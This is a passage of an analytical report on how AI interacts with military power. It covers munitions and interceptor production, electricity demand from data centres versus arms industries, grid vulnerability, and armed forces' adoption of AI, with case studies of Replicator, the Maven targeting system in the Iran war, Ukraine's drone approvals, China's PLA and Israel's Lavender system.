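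North Korea is poor and under heavy sanctions, yet it has supplied millions of shells to a major war because it spent decades preparing for one. It is the strongest counterexample to the claim that munitions confine military power to the richest countries. Shell production is still out of reach for most armed groups and many small states, but a determined government can build it up without a large economy. Advanced interceptors are much harder to produce because they need scarce seekers and chips as well as explosives.

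### American and Chinese industry

In a long war, governments can convert civilian factories to arms production, so the size of a country's whole manufacturing sector matters. In *21st Century Industrial Base for National Defense* (2025), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, expects a war between great powers to last for years and compares the two countries by the size of their manufacturing sectors.

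It estimates that China's economy is 25% larger than America's after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, and that manufacturing's share of the economy is at least twice as large in China as in America. These estimates imply that China's manufacturing output is at least 2.5 times America's. The price adjustment is reasonable for arms that China makes at home with Chinese labour, though it is a poor guide to their quality. The gap would be smaller at market exchange rates.

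American arms production depends on a few specialised contractors, many of which do little civilian work. China's largest arms suppliers also sell to civilian customers, and the government directs them to share technology with the armed forces. The board calculates that five such companies have 45% more revenue than the six largest American arms contractors. It also says that the Pentagon buys from more than 40,000 Chinese suppliers, but this figure is less reliable because it comes from a company's briefing and the footnote still contains a reminder to update the source.

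These figures don't measure how many missiles China can build. A large car industry would help China make cruise missile bodies and shells, but it would not by itself supply propellant or trained missile assemblers. China's advantage should therefore grow with the length of a war, because it would have more time to convert plants. The board recommends that the United States plan to use its own civilian firms and its allies' factories, and thinks this could deter China from starting a long war.

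### What AI could shorten

The JASSM's 53 months give a rough idea of what AI could save. If AI halved the time needed to negotiate a contract, the last missile would arrive three months sooner, a saving of 6%. If it also raised output at existing plants enough to clear the queue, so that the first missile arrived 24 months after the contract, the total would fall to 38 months. Most of the remaining time would be spent making parts and assembling missiles.

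AI has a clear measured success in only one part of this work, scheduling, and that was in a shipyard. In December 2025 the US Navy reported that software from Palantir, an American data company, had cut submarine construction planning at one builder from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes. The planners' time saved is a small part of the years a submarine takes to build. For missiles, similar software could help officials trace lower-level suppliers, whom the Pentagon often can't identify without a special study.

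Using AI for inspection can increase output modestly. Models can examine images of castings and motors for flaws and help engineers find the cause. If a foundry scraps one casting in five, ending all scrap would raise its output by a quarter, but the Patriot programme needs to more than triple its output. Production of every part has to increase together, so the manufacturer also plans to triple production of seekers, according to Army Recognition.

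AI could also have helped with the Stinger by redesigning the seeker around parts still on sale. It can prepare much of the paperwork for certifying such a redesign, but regulators and commanders will still want to see the weapon work in test firings. AI cannot yet replace the missing assembly workers, though capable robots might.

The largest saving may come from firing fewer missiles at each target. If better tracking let a Patriot crew fire one interceptor at each incoming missile instead of two, the same stock would stop twice as many, without a new factory. But the crew would have less chance to correct a miss, and a ballistic missile that gets through can destroy a radar or kill many people.

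Simpler designs can avoid some of the delay. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concluded that existing types of missile could not provide enough combat power within two years to defeat a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and recommended cheaper precision weapons. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed to buy 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, and Anduril is due to deliver the first 1,000 of its model in 2027. The Air Force also wants nearly 27,000 of another type over five years, at $218,000 each. In mid-2026, however, CSIS noted that the cheaper missiles were not yet in production. If Anduril delivers on time, its first 1,000 missiles will have taken a year or two, while the first Tomahawk from a new order takes almost three.

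A weapon that must hit a ballistic missile in flight is harder to simplify. In September 2025, the US Missile Defense Agency set a goal of an interceptor for under $750,000, less than a fifth of the Small Wars Journal's figure of $3.9 million for a Patriot interceptor, but it was still seeking proposals. For now, an AI holder with modest industry is much more likely to succeed in building missiles that can hit distant targets than interceptors that can stop an enemy's missiles.

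## Electricity for computing and for factories

An AI holder that wants to build weapons needs electricity for data centres, which train and run models, and for factories, which make metals, chemicals, batteries and the weapons themselves. The two uses require such different amounts that it is better to count them separately, though writers often combine them and treat a country's power supply as a measure of its military potential.

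### Who has the electricity

The table's national figures come from *Global Electricity Review 2026*, by the energy research group Ember (2026). The data-centre estimates come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report by Spencer and Singh (2026) for the International Energy Agency (IEA). A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. The first column shows demand, which nearly equals generation in these places because they trade little electricity abroad.

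| Place | Demand in 2025 (TWh) | Change on 2024 | New capacity in 2025 | Data-centre use in 2025 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10,573 | About +5% | 378 GW solar, 119 GW wind | 117 |
| United States | About 4,500 | +131 TWh (3%) | Less solar than India | 224 |
| EU | 2,774 | +13.5 TWh (0.5%) | Over 65 GW solar, 15 GW wind | 72 (all of Europe) |
| India | About 2,100 | +49 TWh (2.4%) | 38 GW solar, 6 GW wind, 4 GW hydro | Part of 56 for Asia-Pacific outside China |
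| Russia | About 1,200 | −17 TWh (−1.4%) | No growth in wind or solar output | Roughly 6, with its neighbours |
| Gulf states | No comparable total | Nearly +4% (whole Middle East) | No comparable total | Part of 1.7 for the Middle East |

The rounded totals are calculated from Ember's growth rates and shares. The Russian data-centre figure is the world total minus the regions that Spencer and Singh list, so it is only a rough guide. Ember measures Chinese solar capacity before conversion to alternating current and Indian capacity after it, which somewhat overstates China's capacity relative to India's.

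Evans and Nam (2026) point out in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* that China generates more electricity than the United States, the EU and India combined. Its lead is growing. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the IEA forecasts that China will add about 2,600 TWh of yearly demand by 2030, compared with 570 TWh in India, 420 TWh in the United States and 300 TWh in the EU.

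The United States and China use their new electricity differently. American data centres used 41 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, and the IEA attributes around half of the growth in US demand to them. Chinese data centres used 15 TWh more, about 3% of the growth in China's demand. Almost all of China's extra electricity therefore went to factories, homes and vehicles, and industry has accounted for half of the country's demand growth over the past five years.

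Estimates of data-centre electricity use are less certain than national totals. Evans and Nam report that the Energy Institute, a professional body, put worldwide use at 788 TWh in 2025, while the IEA's figure is 485 TWh. Developers' plans are also a poor guide to future use. They have proposed almost 10 GW of data centres in the Middle East, which would use up to 88 TWh a year, but the IEA's central projection for the region in 2030 is only 3 TWh. Its analysts evidently expect few of these projects to be running by then.

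### One data centre and five million drones

A one-gigawatt data centre at full load uses 8.76 TWh a year (1 GW × 8,760 hours). Actual use would probably be nearer 4.2 TWh, since Spencer and Singh put average load at about 48% of installed capacity.

We can estimate the energy needed to make small drones from CSIS's *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base*, which lists the energy that goes into a kilogram of common materials, from mining to manufacture. CSIS gives no figure for lithium batteries, so the table below uses the figure for circuit boards, the highest on the list, which probably overstates the energy needed to make them. The weights are assumptions for a 2 kg drone without its warhead.

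| Part | Assumed weight | Energy per kg | Energy per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame and propellers (carbon fibre) | 0.6 kg | 286 MJ | 172 MJ |
| Motors (counted as aluminium) | 0.4 kg | 155 MJ | 62 MJ |
| Flight controller, radio and camera (circuit boards) | 0.2 kg | 749 MJ | 150 MJ |
| Battery (counted as circuit boards) | 0.8 kg | 749 MJ | 599 MJ |
| Whole drone | 2 kg | | About 980 MJ |

Making five million drones takes about 1.4 TWh, at 980 megajoules (272 kilowatt-hours) each. The data centre would use that much in eight weeks at full load. Even if each drone weighed 5 kg with its warhead, and every gram took as much energy to make as a gram of circuit board, five million would need 5.2 TWh, or 60% of what the data centre would use in a year at full load. Factories get some of this energy by burning gas or coal directly, so the electricity needed is lower.

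Ukraine is expected to make about five million drones in 2026. Making that many in a year takes a steady supply of about 156 megawatts, equal to 0.03% of American electricity demand. Most of that electricity would not come from Ukraine's grid, because it is used mainly to make parts, and Ukraine still buys many of those from China. A power shortage at home therefore need not stop a country from making drones if it imports the motors and batteries.

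Most AI holders won't need a gigawatt for computing either. Spencer and Singh expect an advanced server rack in 2027 to draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, so a government could run a hundred such racks on the supply of a small town. The small models that steer FPV drones run on the drones themselves. But long tasks done by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. A holder that wants to train leading models, or run very large numbers of agents to design weapons, may therefore run short of electricity for computing long before it runs short for drones.

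### What a wartime arms industry would use

CSIS estimated how much energy the United States would need to make weapons for a five-year war in the Indo-Pacific. It broke major weapons down into materials, multiplied the weight of each material by the energy needed to make each unit of weight, and multiplied the total for each weapon by the number needed in a full mobilisation.

The result was 17.4 petajoules (4.8 TWh) a year, with munitions and uncrewed systems accounting for about 60%, warships for 24% and combat aircraft for 15%. This total is five times the energy for current production, but only a little over half of what a one-gigawatt data centre uses in a year at full load. American energy use as a whole is nearly 5,700 times this total.

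The estimate is too low, as CSIS acknowledges. It covers only some weapons, leaves out the energy for final assembly and uses figures for civilian-grade materials. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would equal only about 1% of American electricity demand. Several experts also told CSIS that budgets would limit arms production well before energy did.

Morgan Bazilian, an energy scholar, and Jahara Matisek, a US Air Force officer, argue in *The Grid is the Arsenal* that electrical capacity is now the defining strategic constraint and that surge capacity depends on available power. They point to how slowly the United States replaces interceptors, but that example is weak support because shortages of seekers, rocket motors and skilled workers already explain most of the delay.

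A country with enough electricity overall can still have local shortages, and these have held back arms production before. During the First World War, power shortages kept chemical, steel and metal plants across the American Northeast below capacity. The government prepared better for the Second World War by surveying the country's generating capacity, controlling where new power stations were built so that supply matched wartime demand, and making utilities connect their networks in "power pools". Industrial and military engineers also improvised supplies at individual plants. American electricity demand rose by 68% between 1939 and 1945, and CSIS credits these measures with preventing shortages from stalling production.

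The wartime rise in electricity, 68% over six years, is about 9% a year. The same rate today would add roughly 400 TWh in the first year, three times what the United States added in 2025 and slightly less than China added. But the wartime figure covers the whole economy, and on CSIS's assumptions a modern mobilisation would need only about 4 TWh more than arms production uses now. The history is more useful as evidence that a government can move power to the plants that need it, if it knows which plants those are. CSIS doubts that the Pentagon knows, because the Pentagon often can't identify its lower-level suppliers.

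The United States now has four primary aluminium smelters, so losing one can matter far more than the national power balance suggests. Aluminium accounts for the largest share of energy in the wartime estimate, about 7 petajoules, and demand for it would rise tenfold from current arms production. At CSIS's rate of 155 megajoules per kilogram, that energy would make about 46,000 tonnes. Century Aluminum and a partner plan to build a smelter that could make more than ten times as much, but only about 20,000 of its planned 500,000 tons a year would be high-purity metal suitable for defence, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awardee to Build First American Aluminum Smelter Since 1980*.

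### Competition for connections, turbines and engines

Data centres and arms suppliers often depend on the same regional grids. PJM, which manages the grid in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, serves 55% of American titanium capacity, 50% of aluminium capacity and 31% of steel capacity. CSIS counted 48.5 GW of planned data centres there, equal to about 30% of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. Texas, with nearly a third of the country's chipmaking capacity, had 163 GW of planned data centres, almost twice its record peak demand.

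Developers will not build all of these projects, and Spencer and Singh warn that project lists greatly overstate future demand. But each application needs a technical study, so projects that never open can still delay a foundry asking for a bigger connection. Connecting a new power project in PJM now takes up to eight years, up from two in the past. PJM's interim chief executive said in early 2026 that the region was unlikely to gain much new generating capacity before 2032.

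A company can avoid the queue by generating its own power, but the equipment is also scarce. Spencer and Singh put the wait for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, at two to three years. Gas turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025. By April 2026 Siemens Energy had sold out its production and was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, mainly for data-centre developers, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026). In September, *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb, 2026) reported delivery dates of 2032 for new orders. The shortage should eventually ease, since GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding production and the Italian maker Ansaldo has returned to the American market (Patel, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, 2026).

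Data centres compete for some of the types of engine that warships use. Tom's Hardware's *Turbine shortage threatens AI datacenters as wait times stretch into 2030* describes data centres, utilities, oil companies and the defence industry seeking the same classes of turbine, including the LM2500, which derives from a jet engine. In May, GE Aerospace (2026) announced an order for an engine from this family for a new US Navy surveillance ship. The order shows that the data-centre and naval markets overlap, but not that a data centre has delayed a ship. A navy that orders a few engines years ahead can probably keep its place in the queue.

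A shortage of workers may be a more immediate problem. Infox.ru's *FT узнала о нехватке ресурсов у ОПК США из‑за дата‑центров* (November 2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, describes American aerospace and defence companies struggling to find labour and production resources because of the boom in data-centre construction.

In an open market, data centres will usually outbid heavy industry for power because they can absorb price rises that aluminium makers, for example, cannot. Spencer and Singh estimate that an advanced data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build and equip, or $40 billion to $50 billion for a gigawatt. If electricity prices rose by $50 per megawatt-hour, the owner of a one-gigawatt centre would pay at most $438 million more a year, which is about 1% of that investment and far less than the cost of leaving the chips idle.

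The Hawesville smelter in Kentucky is the clearest example. It was North America's largest producer of high-purity aluminium, according to Fastmarkets' *Century’s Hawesville smelter to close as energy soars, Aluminium prices slump*. Century Aluminum shut it in 2022 after power costs tripled, initially planning to keep it closed for 9 to 12 months. In February 2026, Century announced the sale of the site to TeraWulf, which will build a data-centre campus there for AI and other heavy computing (*Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus*, 2026). Alcoa, another American producer, has been trying to sell ten former smelter sites, helped by data centres' demand for power infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026).

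The Hawesville smelter shut down before the boom in AI data centres, so AI did not cause the closure. But the sale makes the smelter much harder to reopen in a war, because the site and its grid connection will have another use. Competition for sites and grid connections is slower than competition for current power supplies, and it may do more lasting damage to surge capacity.

A wartime government could overrule the market and redirect power from data centres to factories. American data centres used 224 TWh in 2025, so about 2% of their supply would cover CSIS's wartime estimate. However, the power would have to reach the right plants, and a government that relied on AI for intelligence and weapons design would have reason to keep the data centres running. CSIS recommends giving critical arms suppliers protected status in grid planning. It also recommends faster permits and finance for power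 stations, transmission lines and pipelines. The American Gas Foundation supported the study, which is a possible source of bias in its case for pipelines. The figures for total energy use suggest there would be no national shortage.

### Countries with power and countries with weapons

Electricity supply alone does not seem to be a strong limit on weapons production. The Gulf states have plenty of electricity but have not found it easy to make weapons, while Ukraine has managed to make them despite shortages.

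Gulf governments have cheap energy and the money to build more power stations. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that electricity demand across the Middle East rose nearly 4% in 2025. Yet Gulf states import most of their advanced weapons and can wait years for delivery. More generating capacity would help them run AI models or smelt aluminium, but it would not give them missile seekers, experienced engineers or a supplier of rocket propellant.

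Russia has repeatedly bombed Ukraine's power stations and substations since 2022, but Ukrainian drone production has kept rising steeply. Assembling drones takes little power, and small workshops can use generators or move. Ukraine would have been much more exposed if it had also been smelting the metal and making the battery cells for them.

The EU uses more than twice as much electricity as Russia, but Russia makes more artillery shells. North Korea, a major supplier of shells to Russia, has long had power shortages. A government can supply arms plants from a weak grid by giving them priority, which leaves less electricity for everyone else.

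Fuel can be a tighter limit than generating capacity. The 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz temporarily removed nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), average wholesale power prices in the EU and Japan were more than 30% higher that spring than a year earlier, while American prices hardly changed. Bangladesh and Pakistan, which depend on imported gas and are much more sensitive to its price, had to restrict consumption. A poor country that has AI but imports its fuel could therefore lose industrial output because of a war it isn't fighting.

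Electricity matters most in a war where a country has to make everything itself for years. It would then need to power mines, smelters, chemical works, chip plants and converted civilian factories as well as missile assembly. The estimate for five million drones includes none of this, and CSIS's total includes only part of it. China's large and growing electricity supply is an advantage in such a war. A country preparing for a short regional war, or stockpiling drones to deny an invader victory, can do most of the energy-intensive work beforehand or buy the parts from abroad.

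### When the enemy attacks the grid

A country with ample electricity in peacetime may lose much of it in war. How much it loses depends on how its grid is built and how quickly engineers can repair it, so total generation is a poor guide to wartime supply.

A winter storm in Texas in February 2021 gives some idea of the industrial damage a power failure can do. Extreme cold cut gas supplies just as demand for electricity rose, and authorities asked the chipmakers Samsung, NXP and Infineon to shut their plants so that homes could have power. The companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of unfinished chips and weeks of production. An enemy could try to cause a similar failure, and would time it to do the most harm. In PJM's region, one large failure could interrupt titanium, aluminium and steel production at the same time.

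Repairs after an attack could take far longer than they did after the storm, because a missile or sabotage can destroy transformers, while a storm that freezes a gas pipeline usually leaves most of them intact. New transformers take two to three years to arrive, so the number of spares in storage may matter more than the number of power stations. Bazilian and Matisek's argument here is stronger than their claim about missile production, and they recommend that the United States make and stockpile more grid parts.

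A one-gigawatt data centre is also a large target, with up to $50 billion of equipment on one site. Spencer and Singh note that attackers have already targeted data centres in conflict zones. Gulf states that build them to gain AI power would be placing them within range of Iranian missiles. Attacks on other sites in the region can also affect the chip supply. Before the 2026 war, Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use for cooling. Strikes on its Ras Laffan complex then disrupted production.

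Larger countries have more spare capacity, but also more equipment to defend. China has built over 30,000 km of ultra-high-voltage lines to carry power from its interior to its coastal factories. These lines let it use distant dams, coal plants and solar farms, and would let it reroute some power after an attack. But the power passes through a limited number of converter stations and substations, which an enemy could try to hit.

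An attacker doesn't need an industry as large as its target's to do this kind of damage. Spencer and Singh expect AI to make cyberattacks on energy systems easier and more powerful, so an attacker that could never match American or Chinese arms production might still interrupt it. The defender can limit the damage by keeping spare transformers, installing generators at critical plants and stockpiling finished parts, such as drone motors, that remain available during an outage.

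## Fitting AI into armed forces

An armed force with good AI models, enough weapons and a secure power supply still has to change how it buys equipment, trains soldiers and makes decisions before AI helps it much. Rich countries often find this difficult. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, developed a theory of when they fail and who gains when they do. The theory centres on *adoption capacity*, the money and organisational change a military needs before it can use a new technology at scale.

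### Money and organisational change as separate hurdles

The financial hurdle depends on the cost of each unit and whether civilian companies already make the underlying technology. The organisational hurdle depends on how much the technology changes what a service sees as its main job and whether it threatens the status of the people who run the service, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

A technology can be expensive but require little reorganisation, or the reverse, and this affects who benefits. A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* of Horowitz's 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, summarises the main cases. Nuclear weapons cost enormous sums but required little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to change how it recruits, trains and plans. Older groups that had done well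 with other methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

Aircraft carriers were difficult on both counts. The British navy invented them in 1918 but was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so it used carrier aircraft mainly to spot for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy them and failed. Most countries didn't try and instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to use against carriers.

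The theory therefore predicts that large, established militaries will gain from technology that improves what they already do, especially if it is expensive. Newcomers have their best chance when a technology makes the established way of fighting obsolete. AI can have either effect. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz expected little resistance to software that finds objects in drone video, because it threatens no powerful group of officers. Replacing a few crewed fighters with swarms of cheap drones would threaten many officers. Horowitz blamed this kind of resistance for the American military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land on an aircraft carrier by itself.

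The theory is difficult to test because it is hard to measure an organisation's flexibility before seeing whether it adapts. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age as the measure, and critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argue that its size would be better. The theory is more useful for predicting which uses of AI will meet resistance than for predicting which countries will overcome it.

### Eight barriers in the American armed forces

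Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, examined how this resistance works in practice in a study published in August 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The study draws on Steckler's own experience and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence technology companies and universities. Steckler chose autonomous drones as the test case because they are among the hardest uses of AI to adopt. Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight groups, which often overlap, and considers what would happen to each in a total war against an equal opponent.

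| Barrier | Example | Likely effect of total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that run on small devices do about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | A general said in 2016 that too many drones would take money from crewed aircraft | Slows the early stages, then gives way |
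| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one type of drone | Falls quickly |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American companies cannot yet replace some Chinese parts | Output rises, but missing parts and high wages remain |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 | Speeds up, though commanders still want a minimum of safety |
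| Integration | Friendly drones and jammers interfere with each other's radio signals | Remains complex however urgent the war |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Some steps speed up, but people still approve the use of force |

Steckler's most detailed example involves several of these barriers. In Iraq in 2006, an experimental Army unit paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, and its commander said that mission success rose from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014, the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone that took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that an Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. The Army still continued the pairing until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's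 own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing, so officers had little reason to report that the idea wasn't working.

Total war would give armed forces a reason to adopt AI and would end most arguments over budgets. The United States set up its War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor, but it had already spent two years preparing while others fought, and haste still caused problems. The B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and the United States lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy. Steckler concludes that what a force has built, tested and trained with before a war will matter far more than what it can improvise once the war has begun.

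The study does not estimate how many months each barrier adds, and most of its examples come from one very large military. Its finding about total war is a judgement based on history. Three recent cases with numerical data help test it.

### Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to give its forces several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblade attack drones that cost about $100,000 each. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

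Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause of the shortfall. The Pentagon's leaders wanted to avoid creating a new bureaucracy, so they paid for the programme from the armed services' existing budgets. The services then insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the drones. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft and another managed it as a munition. Limited factory capacity also contributed. The units that received the drones got no new doctrine for fighting with them.

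T.S. Allen, a former director of the programme, defended it by saying that thousands more drones were on contract and still coming off the assembly line (Aviation Today, 2025). If so, Replicator was more a late programme than a failed one. A few hundred weapons in two years is quick by the Pentagon's usual standards but very slow for a large war. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, so even 900 would last it less than two and a half hours, although most of its drones are much simpler than a Switchblade.

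### Maven and the air war against Iran

Maven had a much easier path through the Pentagon, as Horowitz's theory would predict, because it helps existing staffs do their existing work. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the software, built by Palantir, handles a strike:

1. AI models search satellite images and drone video and draw a box around each possible target.
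2. A map combines these detections with other intelligence. In 2024, one American command's version drew on 179 sources of data.
3. A person checks the target and asks for ways to attack it.
4. The software ranks the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The person orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Maven's founding director said staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

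An American intelligence official gave the best-known figures for Maven's speed. Before Maven, staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision raised this to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000.

American forces then struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, an average of about 342 a day. They hit over 1,000 in the first 24 hours, but after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026). At 5,000 targets a day, Maven could process 10 to 17 times that many. Even the older figure of 1,000 a day would have been enough on most days. Something other than processing speed must have limited the strikes, probably the supply of aircraft and weapons or the number of targets worth hitting. This is consistent with AI and physical capacity being complements,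 although staff may have used the spare processing speed to choose better targets.

The first day's total may also overstate Maven's effect. CSIS calls it ten times what was possible before Maven. But *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the pace as more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion, which implies that American forces could already strike hundreds of targets a day without Maven. Planners can also prepare a target list for the first day of a war months ahead. Maven's largest gain is probably that fewer people can do the work and respond to new targets faster.

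Faster targeting did not bring strategic success. Iran's missile launches fell sharply after the first week, so the bombing had some effect, but the April ceasefire collapsed within months. Steckler compares the number of targets to the number of bombing sorties in Vietnam, which was a poor guide to who was winning. Nobody can know how the campaign would have gone without Maven, but finding launchers and headquarters quickly doesn't ensure that destroying them will make a government give in.

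Accuracy is another limit. In Army tests in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon has published no newer figures and has weakened its ability to measure accuracy by cutting the staff of its independent testing office in 2025. They put the cut at about half, while Steckler puts it at nearly three-quarters.

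On the first day of the war, a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a specific AI error. If so, faster processing would not have helped, and it can leave people less time to notice outdated records.

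The Pentagon can take a long time to install even software it badly wants. A 2026 strategy requires it to adopt new models within 30 days of release, but certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon also relied on Anthropic alone for language models on its classified networks until a dispute between them over limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In May 2026 it raised the number of authorised suppliers to eight. A small country renting a foreign company's model would have much less bargaining power in such a dispute, though it could switch to an open-weight model and run it on its own computers.

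Computing power could also become a constraint. Daily use of Maven's generative AI peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, worried more about keeping up with this demand than about the enemy.

### Ukraine's two-week approvals

Before 2022, Ukraine took an average of one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. Steckler reports that it now takes as little as two weeks. At that speed, a manufacturer could get up to 26 new versions approved each year, compared with one under a one-year process, which matters a great deal when the enemy keeps changing its jammers.

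Ukraine can do this because most of the drones are cheap and a failure costs little. One soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Ukraine also changed who helps equip its forces. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes how charities raise money for equipment that units need within days, and how a programme called Brave1 moves civilian technology into combat within weeks. Software developers work close to the front and update their products during the fighting.

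Ukrainian leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed crude. The threat to the country eventually changed their minds, but only after Russia had gained an early advantage. This fits Steckler's prediction that total war overcomes cultural resistance in the military, and it also shows that delay can lead to a loss of territory.

The two-week figure applies to simple weapons that people still control. Ukraine took much longer to start using the F-16, an American fighter jet. The United States agreed to the transfer in May 2023, and top Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months, with crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently. The war removed much of the paperwork for drones, but people still needed time to learn to fly and maintain a complicated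 aircraft.

Ruzic concludes more broadly that shortages and pressure can make armed forces adapt faster than wealth does. The main example is Russia's Lancet, an attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Its engineers respond to complaints from the front within weeks, while Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years. The evidence that the Lancet is effective is weaker, since its reported hit rate of 77.7% is a Russian claim. Russia also has a large arms industry, so the case is weak evidence of what a small country could do. Ruzic accepts that shortages can reduce capability when they cut off essential technology or talent, and that other countries could copy parts of Ukraine's system but not the conditions that sustain it.

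### China's army

China's leaders see AI as essential to matching or surpassing the American armed forces by mid-century, according to Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026). *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, uses thousands of procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 to show that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is trying to buy a wide range of AI, for uses that include decision support and combining data from many sensors. The requests don't show whether PLA units can use this AI.

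Chinese specialists have had doubts about fitting AI into their armed forces. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles. In these, specialists worried about collecting and managing military data, building advanced sensors and keeping communications working in an intense war. They also criticised the PLA's technical standards and testing, and many did not trust AI enough to use it in combat. Some of these complaints may now be out of date, and many of the specialists had no access to secret programmes.

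More recent complaints are about people. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China’s rapid weapon development?* (2026) describes a Chinese military article warning that equipment is only "cold steel" if troops can't operate it effectively. The article did not name the units or say how common the problem was. According to the title of Tang (2026), *The PLA’s Joint Operations Training Reform Remains in an Exploratory Phase*, training for joint operations, in which different services fight together, was still at an exploratory stage in early 2026. Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026) finds that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut to make up for a lack of combat experience.

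In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz argued that China's huge stores of data on its population will not help it train the models most relevant to war, whereas the United States has decades of combat records. Simulated battles could partly make up for China's lack of combat data.

The PLA's command structure may be harder to change. Communist Party commissars share authority with commanders, and Larry Wortzel, an American specialist on the PLA, told The Washington Times (2025) that this may slow decisions made with AI. Repeated purges have removed many senior officers. An article in The Runway, an Australian air force publication, argues that China is using AI to compensate for their loss, but that political pressure distorts the data the AI depends on. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that the PLA's newspaper called for faster adoption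 of AI after the Iran war. But according to War on the Rocks, the newspaper has also repeatedly insisted that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war.

Ruzic argues that China also has advantages, because it has regular channels for moving civilian AI into military use and a central authority that can set common standards, and the Pentagon has neither. This account relies on published doctrine and observed exercises, because outsiders can't see how the PLA's institutions work. The public criticism is also ambiguous, since the military press may print it to push officers to improve. The evidence shows that China has many of the same difficulties as the United States, but not which country is ahead. China's factories could therefore give it less of an advantage at the start of a war than their output suggests.

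### Large powers and threatened small ones

Israel is the clearest example of a small country using AI in war on a large scale. It said it struck 11,000 targets in the first 23 days of its 2023 campaign in Gaza, which Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, calculates as about 478 a day. That is more than the American average in Iran, but Israel's targets were easier to reach, because Gaza is small and next door, while American forces had to strike across a large country with air defences.

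Israel's experience also shows how speed can weaken human checks. A +972 Magazine investigation cited by Kane and Chaudhry reported that an AI system called Lavender flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged. Reviewers spent around 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

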